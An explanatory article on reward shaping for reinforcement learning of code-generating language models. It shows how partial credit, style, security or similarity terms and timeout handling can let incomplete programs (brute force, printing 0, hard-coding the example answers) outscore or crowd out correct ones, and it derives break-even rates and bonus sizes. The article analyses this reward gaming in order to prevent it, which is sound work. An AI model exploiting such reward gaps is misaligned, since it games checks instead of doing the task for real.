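# Reward shaping for language-model code generation and the risk of incomplete programs outscoring correct ones

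## How generated programs are scored during training

Reinforcement learning for code generation trains a language model on programs it has written. Software runs each program against a set of tests and converts the outcome into a number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more likely and programs with low rewards less likely. Reward shaping adds credit for partial success, such as compiling or passing seven tests out of ten. Designers add this credit because a model can write dozens of programs for a hard problem without producing one that works. If only working programs were rewarded, those attempts would all score the same, and the optimiser could not tell which were better. But if the amounts of partial credit are wrong, a program that does part of the task can receive a higher reward on average than an attempt at the whole task, and training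 will then make the model more likely to write incomplete programs.

### From a problem statement to a reward

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) defines these steps for writing code. The state is the text so far, including the problem statement, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word fragment or symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the reward typically arrives only once the program is complete. Earlier stages of training teach a model to reproduce existing code, which improves correctness only indirectly, while reinforcement learning directly raises the expected reward.

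At each training step, the model writes several programs for each problem in a batch, and the programs for one problem form a rollout group. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or 1,024 programs per update, and ran 768 updates. Each program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or hostile code from damaging the machine, and under a time limit, since some programs never stop. Li and colleagues set the limit at three times the running time of a known correct solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. The optimiser then uses the rewards to update the model's weights, and the updated model writes the programs for the next batch.

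Generated programs are scored with tests because comparing them with a reference solution works badly for code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) pointed out that very different programs can do exactly the same thing. When they scored Codex's programs by textual similarity to a reference solution, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. So they counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which is still the usual definition. Each test feeds the program an input and checks the output.

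Scoring relies on tests, which are known to miss some errors. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests, and almost every model's score fell, in one setting by as much as 28.9%. Some programs that had passed all the original tests were wrong. In this field, "correct" therefore means only that a program passes every test that comes with its problem. An incomplete program fails at least one of those tests, whether or not it compiles and runs.

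The two most important ways to turn test results into a reward are the all-or-nothing reward and the pass rate. The all-or-nothing reward, or binary reward, is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the fraction of tests the program passes. Using the pass rate as the reward is one form of partial credit, meaning any reward for a program that does not pass every test.

### Five programs for one problem

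Take a problem with ten tests, and suppose that the policy has written five programs for it.

Program A does not parse because a bracket is missing. Program B parses but crashes on every test. Program C runs to the end but prints the same wrong answer for every input, so it passes no tests. Program D uses brute force, which is fast enough for the eight tests with small inputs but too slow for the two with large ones. Program E passes all ten tests.

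| Program | Behaviour | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | does not parse | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | parses, crashes | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | runs, prints a fixed wrong answer | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | brute force, times out on two tests | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| E | solves the problem | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives D zero, the same score as a file that does not parse. Scoring by pass rate gives D a positive reward, but A, B and C still get zero. Designers who want to separate those three use staged rewards, which also give credit for parsing and for running without a crash.

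Programs like Program D occur in practice. Li and colleagues print one, written for a problem that gives a grid of integers and asks, for each cell, for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. The program multiplies the whole grid into one very large integer and divides it by each cell in turn. It passes 84% of the tests, but the arithmetic is too slow for the rest. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of program in 2021. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a large collection of programming tasks. The figure would have been 7.94% if it had included programs that timed out on some tests but failed no others.

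### Baselines and advantages

In the simplest method, REINFORCE, the optimiser adjusts the weights to make each sampled program more likely, in proportion to its reward. This works on average but is noisy. If program D earns 0.8 and program E earns 1, the optimiser makes both more likely, and only the small difference between the two adjustments indicates which is better.

Training usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy ordinarily earns on that problem, from each program's reward to get its advantage. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, explain that a suitable baseline reduces the variance of the update without biasing it. It adds no bias because the probabilities of all possible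 programs must add up to one, so a constant push on every program, weighted by how often the policy writes it, cancels out on average.

Ahmadian and colleagues favour a method with the name REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, in which the baseline for each program is the mean reward of the others in its group. For a group of G programs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of program i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

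Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its baseline is the mean of the whole group, program i included, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Both methods assign the advantage to the program as a whole. When GRPO uses only a final reward, every token in the program gets the same advantage, so a correct helper function in a failing program becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure.

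The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns during training to predict the reward from the text so far. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change probabilities by a large amount at once. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this clipping, and GRPO keeps it but drops the critic.

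Both critic-free methods, RLOO and GRPO, compute a program's advantage from its distance from the group mean. RLOO multiplies that distance by G/(G − 1) and GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, so for the same rewards the two advantages always have the same sign. GRPO's division matters most when success is rare. Under all-or-nothing reward, a single correct program among 16 gets an advantage of 1.00 from RLOO and 3.87 from GRPO. With eight correct programs among the 16, each gets 0.53 from RLOO and 1.00 from GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on very hard and very easy problems among GRPO's biases.

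Here are the advantages of the five programs when they form one group.

| Program | All-or-nothing, GRPO | All-or-nothing, RLOO | Pass rate, GRPO | Pass rate, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.99 | +0.55 |
| E | +2.00 | +1.00 | +1.44 | +0.80 |

(The GRPO columns divide by the standard deviation of the five rewards as a complete population. Conventions vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes in its account of the method; with G − 1 in the denominator, E's 2.00 becomes 1.79. The signs stay the same.)

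Switching from the all-or-nothing reward to the pass rate turns D's advantage from negative to positive, so the optimiser makes brute-force programs like D more likely instead of less likely. It reinforces D nearly 70% as strongly as it reinforces E. E's larger advantage helps only if the group contains a program like E.

### When no program in the group passes

Suppose the problem is hard and the policy has produced only A, B, C and D. Under all-or-nothing reward, all four rewards are 0, and so is their mean. Every advantage is therefore zero and the weights do not change, although this group took as much computing time as any other. A group in which every program passes has the same effect, since each reward and the mean are both 1. Both are uninformative groups. Penalizing failure does not change this. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for competition mathematics, gives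 wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but a group of identical rewards still yields no gradient because the baseline drops with the rewards.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, work out how often this happens. If each program independently has probability p of being correct, all G are correct with probability pᴳ and all G fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of an uninformative group is the sum,

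pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of 16, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time produces an uninformative group 44% of the time. This rises to 85% at a success rate of 1% and 98% at 0.1%, so the policy gets the fewest updates from the problems where it has the most to learn.

Because the formula is convex in p, a training set of mixed difficulty has more uninformative groups than its average success rate would suggest. In the extreme case, the policy always fails half the problems and always solves the other half, so its average success rate is 50% but every group is uninformative. Real training sets tend toward this extreme. In one of Nie and colleagues' runs on school mathematics, with groups of four, over two thirds of the groups produced no update.

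The probability that at least one program in a group passes has another use, as the standard yardstick for code models. It goes by the name pass@k: the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Evaluators estimate it by drawing n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. Chen and colleagues give the unbiased estimate, which they average over problems:

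pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct program. If 2 of 16 programs pass, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 0.45. Plugging the observed success rate of 1/8 into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives 0.41, a systematic underestimate that the formula avoids. A model's pass@1 can improve while its pass@16 stays flat or falls, if it becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but solves no new ones. A program that passes only some of the tests counts as a failure under pass@k. Chen and colleagues chose not to report the share of tests passed on APPS, a measure the benchmark's creators had included only because so few programs passed every test that the strict scores were noisy.

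The problem of uninformative groups can be reduced without changing the all-or-nothing reward. Larger groups help but require more sampling. *DAPO* keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. This keeps the batch full but excludes any problem that the policy never solves. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed baseline, so that a correct answer always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then lowers the probability of all of them, and Nie and colleagues prove that on average the displaced probability makes a correct answer more likely. On their mathematics task, this method reached 73.8% accuracy with groups of four, against 28.4% for the group mean, but with groups of eight the gap shrank to 85.8% against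 81.7%. In code generation, the fixed baseline would penalize A and D equally, even though one of them nearly works.

Partial credit is appealing because it does register this. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook for training on a few graphics cards, recommends supervised training on worked examples first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. In the group without E, the mean pass rate is 0.2, and GRPO gives A, B and C an advantage of −0.58 each and D an advantage of +1.73, which is the effect Verma would want.

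The optimiser now has a signal, but it favours only programs like D. This may be useful if such programs are a stage on the way to programs like E. It may equally lead to a policy that writes a brute-force search for every problem, scores 0.8 each time, and can gain only another 0.2 from a correct solution, which it rarely finds. A smaller reward for D would weaken this incentive, and rewards for parsing and running would create new incentives to write programs like B and C. Designers must therefore decide how much reward programs A to D can receive without drawing the model away from E.

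## Reward weights under which incomplete programs earn more than correct ones

Most published rewards for generated code are versions of one sum:

R = w_c·[compiles] + w_e·[runs] + w_p·(pass rate) + B·[passes every test] + auxiliary terms

Each bracket equals 1 if the program meets the condition and 0 otherwise. For Python, "compiles" means that the file parses, and "runs" means that the program finishes without crashing. Only a program that passes every test can earn the completion bonus, B. An auxiliary term is any component that a failing program can earn and a correct one can miss, such as a score for style, security or similarity to a reference solution. The reward is all-or-nothing when B is 1 and everything else is zero, and it equals the pass rate when w_p is 1 and everything else is zero.

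Some rewards that use negative numbers are the same sum shifted by a constant. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training code models on unit-test results, gives −1 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and +1 for one that passes them all. Setting w_c = 0.4, w_e = 0.3, w_p = 0 and B = 1.3, then subtracting 1, gives these values. Shifting every reward by the same amount does not change how programs compare, and subtracting a baseline removes the shift anyway.

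### The ranking without auxiliary terms

Suppose that no weight is negative and there are no auxiliary terms. A program that passes every test must have compiled and run, so it collects the whole sum, w_c + w_e + w_p + B. An incomplete program passes at most T − 1 of the T tests and collects at most w_c + w_e + w_p·(T − 1)/T. The correct program is therefore ahead by at least

w_p/T + B

This difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever w_p or B is positive. The weights for compiling and running cancel out, so even large values cannot make an incomplete program score higher than a correct one.

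The argument requires every correct program to meet the condition for each lower step. Printing some output is such a condition if the tests expect output, but compiling without warnings is not, because a correct program can trigger a warning. A reward for compiling without warnings is therefore an auxiliary term, even though it looks like a stricter version of w_c.

### How auxiliary terms change the ranking

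Let the auxiliary terms add up to something between a lowest and a highest value, and call the difference their range. In the worst case, the correct program gets the lowest value, and an incomplete program that misses a single test gets the highest. The correct program still wins only if

w_p/T + B > range of the auxiliary terms

With 100 tests, a weight of w_p = 1 on the fraction passed and no completion bonus, failing one test lowers the reward by only 0.01. The other reward terms must therefore vary by less than 0.01 in total to guarantee that a correct program outscores an incomplete one. A style score worth up to 0.05 would be enough to put a tidy program that fails one test above an untidy one that passes them all.

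The margin depends on the test suite as well as on the weights. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has three tests per problem, which gives a margin of 0.33 when w_p = 1 and B = 0. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 21.2 tests per problem in APPS, which reduces the margin to about 0.05. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but it also reduces the reward for passing the last one, though not the completion bonus. The same auxiliary term can therefore be harmless on one dataset and harmful on another.

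One published reward can score an incomplete program above a correct one. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trains a model to write code that both works and avoids insecure constructs, using a reward of 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score. The functional score rises in stages: 0 for a syntax error, 0.2 for parsing, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and then 0.6 + 0.4 × pass rate. The security score ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from Bandit, a tool that scans Python source for risky patterns such as calls to eval, which executes text as code.

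In the combined reward, the pass rate has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, there is no completion bonus, and the security term has a range of 0.4. The condition requires 0.24/T to exceed 0.4, which is impossible even with a single test. A program that only prints 0 has no security findings and earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A correct program earns 0.6 plus 0.4 times its security score, so it earns less than the program that prints 0 whenever its security score is below 0.4. A program that has no security findings and passes 80% of the tests earns 0.95, more than any correct program with a security score below 0.88.

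The weights were meant to "slightly prioritize functional correctness", but a reward that gives 76% of the maximum for printing 0 does not do so. The scoring is partly defensible, because an insecure program that works may do damage once someone deploys it, while a program that prints 0 is only useless. Sijwali and Saha do not explain how they convert Bandit's findings into a score, so it is hard to tell how many findings would push a correct program below 0.4. The problem could not arise in their small pilot evaluation because Bandit flagged nothing, even for the model variant that produced unparseable code on 17 of 20 prompts. A file with a syntax error therefore earned the full 0.4 for security.

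Similarity to a reference solution is a more common auxiliary term. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) consider the test signal too sparse by itself, so their system, PPOCoder, adds two unweighted matching scores to *CodeRL*'s four values. One score is the share of the reference solution's syntax subtrees found in the generated program. The other compares how values pass from one variable to another (data flow).

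A program that passes the tests earns 1.3 more on the test signal than one that fails. The syntax score runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot reverse that ranking alone. If the data-flow score also runs from 0 to 1, the two together can differ by up to 2, which is enough to reverse it. For example, a copy of the reference solution with one comparison reversed might score 0.95 on both and earn −0.3 + 1.9 = 1.6. A correct program that uses another algorithm and scores 0.25 on both would earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This weakness led the Codex team to stop scoring by similarity.

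PPOCoder's reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. This KL penalty is common in language-model training and is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. It too is an auxiliary term, because it is larger for a correct program that the pretrained model would hardly ever have written than for a familiar wrong one. In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained code models with a test-based reward modelled on PPOCoder and RLTF, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and programs of up to 512 tokens. At that coefficient, a correct program loses a lead of 1.3 once its unweighted penalty is 26 higher than the failing program's, or about 0.05 per token over 512 tokens. Chai and colleagues did not observe this, but the calculation suggests counting the KL penalty in the range.

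A simple way to keep an auxiliary term from making incomplete programs outscore correct ones is to apply it only to programs that pass every test. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) reward speed only in correct programs, because a fast wrong program is useless. Failing programs get fixed scores: −0.05 if the response contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it does not run successfully and 0.10 if it runs but gives wrong output.

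A correct program's score depends on how its running time compares with those of an unoptimised baseline and an expert's version. The main component is the fraction of the gap between those two times that the program closes, limited to between 0 and 1. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, and matching or beating the expert adds another 0.10, for a maximum of 1.26. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version 2, a program that takes 6 seconds has closed half the gap and earns 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. A correct program that is slower than the baseline would earn nothing under these rules, so Jing and colleagues set a floor of 0.15, which is 0.05 above the best failing score and ensures that no failing program can outrank a correct one.

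### Safe programs and risky attempts

Training can steer the policy away from attempting a correct program even when correct programs always score highest. The ranking compares finished programs, but when the policy starts writing an efficient algorithm, the attempt may succeed, or it may crash and earn less than a modest program would have.

Suppose that the policy can reliably write an incomplete program worth s. Alternatively it can attempt a full solution, which succeeds with probability q and earns R_full, or fails and earns f, where f is less than s. The attempt is worth q·R_full + (1 − q)·f on average. This exceeds s only if

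q > (s − f) / (R_full − f)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. Below it, the safe incomplete program earns more on average than the attempt.

The trade-off between these options takes effect through the training update, not through a choice the model makes before writing. Suppose a group of 16 programs for one problem contains eight copies of a brute-force solution with a pass rate of 0.8 and eight attempts at an efficient algorithm. Two of those attempts pass every test and six crash. With the pass rate as the reward, the group mean is 0.525, so each brute-force program has an advantage of +0.275, each correct program +0.475 and each crash −0.525. The two correct programs get the largest individual increases, but the eight attempts at the efficient algorithm have a total advantage of −2.2, while the eight brute-force programs have +2.2. The successful and failed attempts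 probably share their opening lines and basic idea, and the update makes those shared parts less likely.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the same programs have a mean of 0.125, and the totals are +1.0 for the attempts and −1.0 for the brute-force programs. The attempts succeed a quarter of the time, which is below the break-even rate of 0.8 under the pass-rate reward but above the break-even rate of 0 under the all-or-nothing reward.

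Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the break-even rate unchanged. Only the position of s between f and R_full matters. *CodeRL*'s score of −0.3 for a failed test lies 19% of the way from a crash to a full pass, so although negative, it has the same effect as a reward of 0.19 on a scale where a crash earns 0 and a correct program earns 1.

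### Break-even rates of published rewards

The scores below are for the five example programs under several rewards. Program A does not parse, B crashes on every test, C prints the same wrong answer each time, D uses brute force and times out on two of ten tests, and E is correct.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
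| *CodeRL*; test signal of Shojaee and colleagues | −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 or −0.6 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, coarse and adaptive terms | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.44 or 0.14 | 2 |
| Adaptive formula alone | −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Sijwali and Saha, functional score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Weights 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Jing and colleagues | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.05 | 0.15 to 1.26 |

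The reinforcement part of RLTF's training objective is a sum of three terms. The coarse term uses *CodeRL*'s values, and the adaptive term is −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate. The fine-grained term, which the table leaves out, penalizes the line that caused an error, or the whole program when no single line caused it. The "adaptive formula alone" is a simpler variant that a designer might derive from RLTF. It uses −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate for programs that run and *CodeRL*'s values for those that do not. The weights 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8, for compiling, running and pass rate, illustrate a reward that puts most of its weight on the tests.

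Program D has two possible scores in some rows because the rules don't make clear how to classify a timeout. CodeRL and PPOCoder distinguish compile errors, runtime errors and failed tests, and a timeout could count as either of the last two. Liu and colleagues define a failure as a program that runs but misses its functional or performance requirements, which seems to include a slow program, but they list timeouts among the errors. If a timeout is a failure, D gets −0.3 from the coarse term and 0.74 from the adaptive term. If it is an error, the coarse term falls to −0.6, and the fine-grained term subtracts another 0.3 across the whole program. Both figures assume that tests that time out count as failed tests in the pass rate, which the formula does not specify. RLPF's four failure categories also leave unclear whether D failed to run or ran with wrong output.

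SecureCodeRL also doesn't specify a stage for timeouts, though Sijwali and Saha estimate that timeouts make up about 8% of failures. D passes some tests, so it most naturally falls in the last stage and earns 0.92.

The next table gives the success rate above which an attempt earns more on average than program C or program D. The papers publish the scores but not these rates, which were calculated separately. In the first two columns of figures, a failed attempt crashes, like B. In the last, it runs but passes no tests, like C.

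| Reward | Safe program C, failure crashes | Safe program D, failure crashes | Safe program D, failure runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *CodeRL*; test signal of Shojaee and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.19 or 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, coarse and adaptive terms | 0.10 | 0.46 or 0.36 | 0.40 or 0.28 |
| Adaptive formula alone | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
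| Sijwali and Saha, functional score | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weights 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Jing and colleagues, fastest correct program | 0.04 | 0.04 or 0 | 0 |
| Jing and colleagues, slowest correct program | 0.50 | 0.50 or 0 | 0 |

The rates for program C vary because the rewards give such different credit for running without a crash. Under SecureCodeRL, a policy that can always print something maximizes its reward by attempting a real solution only if its chance of success is at least half. Sijwali and Saha included this stage because about a quarter of the failing programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often after computing a value and discarding it, and they wanted such programs to score above a syntax error. But printing 0 also counts as output, and it is far easier than computing the value and printing that.

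Program C can also earn reward under the pass rate. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the tests split evenly between the two, a program that always prints "yes" passes half of them, so its break-even rate is 0.5.

The break-even rates for program D depend mostly on whether the reward counts how many tests pass. *CodeRL* and RLPF give a program that passes eight tests no more than one that passes none, so they don't especially encourage brute force. However, a group made up of programs like C and D is uninformative under these rewards, because all of them are scored as failed tests. Every reward in the table that counts passed tests has a high break-even rate for D, except RLTF's summed version. Its coarse term acts as a completion bonus, putting E 1.3 above any program that fails a test, on top of the adaptive term. This halves the rate in the last column from 0.80 to 0.40.

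RLPF has two rows because its reward for a correct program varies so much. An attempt that would match the expert's speed is worth making at a success rate of 4%, while one that would produce a correct but slow program needs 50%, because the minimum reward for a correct program, 0.15, is so close to the 0.10 for wrong output. That margin of 0.05 ranks correct programs above those with wrong output, but it gives little reason to risk a failed attempt.

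Under the same formula, the speed reward can also favour risky optimisation over reliable correctness. Suppose a correct but slow program always earns 0.15, while an optimised version earns 1.26 if it works and 0.05 if it crashes. Attempting the optimised version earns more on average if it works more than about 8% of the time (0.10/1.21). A policy that attempts it and fails nine times out of ten therefore earns more on average than one that always writes the slow, correct program. The failing program still earns less than either correct one, but maximising the average reward could make correct programs rarer. Jing and colleagues report that the share of correct programs on held-out tasks rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, so this incentive did not dominate in their training. It would matter more for a model that already solves most of its problems.

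### What a failed attempt earns

The break-even rate depends as much on the reward for failure as on the reward for the safe program. If a failed attempt does not parse, the break-even rate for program C rises from 0.19 to 0.35 under *CodeRL* and from 0.50 to 0.60 under SecureCodeRL's functional score. If the failed attempt runs but prints a wrong answer, it earns the same reward as C, so the model loses nothing by attempting a correct program.

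The last column of the table shows 0.80 for four quite different rewards, and this is no coincidence. When the safe program has pass rate p and the failed attempt runs but passes nothing, the credit for compiling and running cancels out, and the break-even rate is

w_p·p / (w_p + B)

Without a completion bonus, this rate is p. Increasing the weight on the pass rate or adjusting the credit for compiling and running does not change it. Only a bonus for full success or a change to how the reward counts tests can lower it. For example, squaring the pass rate would lower D's 0.80 to 0.64. When the failed attempt crashes, the rate becomes (w_e + w_p·p) / (w_e + w_p + B), so a reward that gives more credit to programs that run has a middle-column value further above 0.80.

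Failed attempts may also pass some tests. If an efficient algorithm has an off-by-one error but still passes five of ten tests, D's break-even rate falls to (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 when the reward is the pass rate. If failed attempts usually pass eight or more, trying the efficient algorithm is at least as good as brute force at any success rate. Partial credit is therefore less dangerous on problems where a nearly correct solution passes most tests than on problems where one mistake makes every output wrong.

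Sijwali and Saha's benchmark offers a rough guide to the mix of failures: about 60% are wrong output, 25% no output, 8% timeouts, 5% crashes and 2% memory errors. If the wrong outputs pass no tests, and timeouts, crashes and memory errors earn only the credit for parsing, the average failure earns about 0.49 under their functional score. Replacing the 0.2 for a crash with this average lowers the break-even rate from 0.50 to 0.22 for program C, and from 0.90 to 0.84 for program D. Assuming a typical failure rather than the worst one therefore removes much of the incentive to print nonsense but hardly any of the incentive to write brute-force solutions.

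These rates are still high for the kind of models people train this way. On the same benchmark, three models of about seven billion parameters passed every test on 14.3%, 7.6% and 1.3% of the problems. Liu and colleagues' 770-million-parameter model solved 1.30% of APPS problems per attempt after supervised training alone. The break-even rate applies to each problem separately, so these averages can mislead. A model that averages 1.3% may solve a few easy problems reliably and most others never. On the problems it almost never solves, every reward in the table with a positive break-even rate favours the safe program.

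Training can still succeed when the rate is below break-even. When Liu and colleagues added their three reward terms one at a time, the share of problems solved per attempt rose from 1.30% to 1.37%, then 1.41% and finally 1.45%. The last term added was the adaptive one, which rewards programs like D. Two features of their training may have helped. Half the steps were supervised training on correct solutions, which continually trains the model to write complete programs. Also, for the coarse and adaptive terms, the baseline was the best program the model had so far written for the problem. Once the model has produced D, another D has an advantage of zero, and only a better program has a positive one. Liu and colleagues did not test these features separately, so the contribution of each is unclear.

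The programs changed in the direction the weights favor. After training a larger, 2.7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found fewer programs with errors and more that passed, but also more that ran and failed a test. Timeouts became slightly more common among the remaining errors. They attribute the increases in failures and timeouts to repaired crashes, because a program that used to stop with an error now gets far enough to fail a test or run out of time. On the five-program scale, some B's became C's and D's.

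The two weaknesses can also add up. Suppose that full solutions to some problem tend to use constructs that Bandit flags, giving a correct program a security score of 0.8. Under SecureCodeRL's combined reward, that program earns 0.92, while a clean program that prints 0 (program C) earns 0.76 and a clean one that crashes earns 0.52. The break-even rate for program C then rises from 0.50 to 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. The correct program still outscores C, but the security term makes attempting a full solution less worthwhile.

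### Choosing the weights

Auxiliary terms are the easier part of the problem to fix. A designer can apply them only to programs that pass every test, as Jing and colleagues do with speed. As long as the lowest-scoring correct program still earns more than the best failing one, the weights don't need to be checked against the number of tests. This restriction sacrifices little for security. It still makes code that passes the tests but has serious security findings earn less than clean code, as Sijwali and Saha want, but it doesn't encourage secure code in programs that fail. If the term has to apply to all programs, the completion bonus should be at least as large as the term's full range. In SecureCodeRL's combined reward, a bonus of 0.4 would keep every correct program above every incomplete one for any number of tests.

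The risk calculation also gives a size for the bonus. Let W be the total credit for partial success, w_c + w_e + w_p. An incomplete program earns less than W, a correct one earns W + B, and in the worst case a failed attempt earns nothing. An attempt with success rate q then beats every incomplete program if

B ≥ W·(1 − q)/q

The bonus must be at least the total partial credit multiplied by the odds against success. The minimum bonus equals the partial credit at a success rate of 50%, and is 4 times as large at 20%, 9 times at 10%, 19 times at 5% and 99 times at 1%. If the maximum reward is scaled to 1, this means total partial credit should not exceed q. If failed attempts nearly always run, w_p can replace W, since the credit for compiling and running is then the same on both sides.

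*CodeRL*'s values correspond to W = 0.7 and B = 1.3, which protects attempts that succeed at least 35% of the time, regardless of the type of failure. The weights 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 have no bonus, so they give no general protection. To make them safe at a success rate of 10%, a designer would have to add a bonus of 9, or equivalently scale the weights down to 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.08 and award the remaining 0.9 for passing every test.

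The rule becomes less useful as q approaches zero, because the permitted partial credit also approaches zero on the very problems for which designers introduced it. On a problem that the policy never solves, no finite bonus makes an attempt worthwhile. Giving D more than C there pays off only if writing D helps the policy find E later, which may not happen. A sensible value for q is therefore the success rate on the hardest problems that the policy sometimes solves, where too much partial credit could discourage attempts that might succeed. The rollout groups already provide an estimate of this rate, although a group of 16 is too small to distinguish a success rate of 1% from zero.

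Weights chosen in this way may not suit another dataset or model. The margin for auxiliary terms depends on the number of tests, the bonus depends on the success rate, and the value of a failed attempt depends on how that model's programs fail. *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains groups of cooperating models, raises a similar objection to hand-designed rewards for individual roles and turns, which need new rules whenever the task format changes. It replaces those rewards with token-by-token guidance from a teacher model, which is an option only for designers who have a stronger model.

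Designers should decide explicitly how to score timeouts rather than leave it to whatever the test software reports, because the choice affects whether the reward encourages brute force. Counting each timed-out test as one failed test gives D credit for the eight it passes, while treating any timeout as a runtime error gives D the same reward as B under *CodeRL*'s values.

A designer can check most of this before training by scoring a few simple programs by hand: an empty file, one that prints 0, one that always answers "yes", a brute-force solution, and one that hard-codes the answers to the examples in the problem statement. (Liu and colleagues note that MBPP sometimes encourages hard-coding because the prompt includes the tests.) Subtracting a typical failed attempt's score from each program's score, then dividing by the difference between the scores of a correct program and that failed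 attempt, gives a break-even rate. This is the share of problems the model must solve for real attempts to earn as much on average as the simple program. If the program that prints 0 has a break-even rate of 50% and the model solves 14% of the problems, the weights need changing before the run starts.

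## What shaping theory and group-relative training imply for the weights

The break-even rates above show how much partial credit a reward can include before incomplete programs earn more on average. A 1999 theorem identifies a kind of extra reward with no such limit, because it leaves the best policy unchanged however large it is. Most partial credit for generated code is not of this kind. The optimiser also works with advantages rather than rewards, and comparing programs within a group can cancel a designer's choice of weights.

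### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best solutions. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger of adding other rewards with a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalizing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

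The remedy is to choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and to pay for changes in that number. A step from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discounting). The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. A lap on the bicycle ends where it began, so the extra rewards along it sum to zero when γ = 1.

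For an episode that ends, the proof is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})]

Every potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

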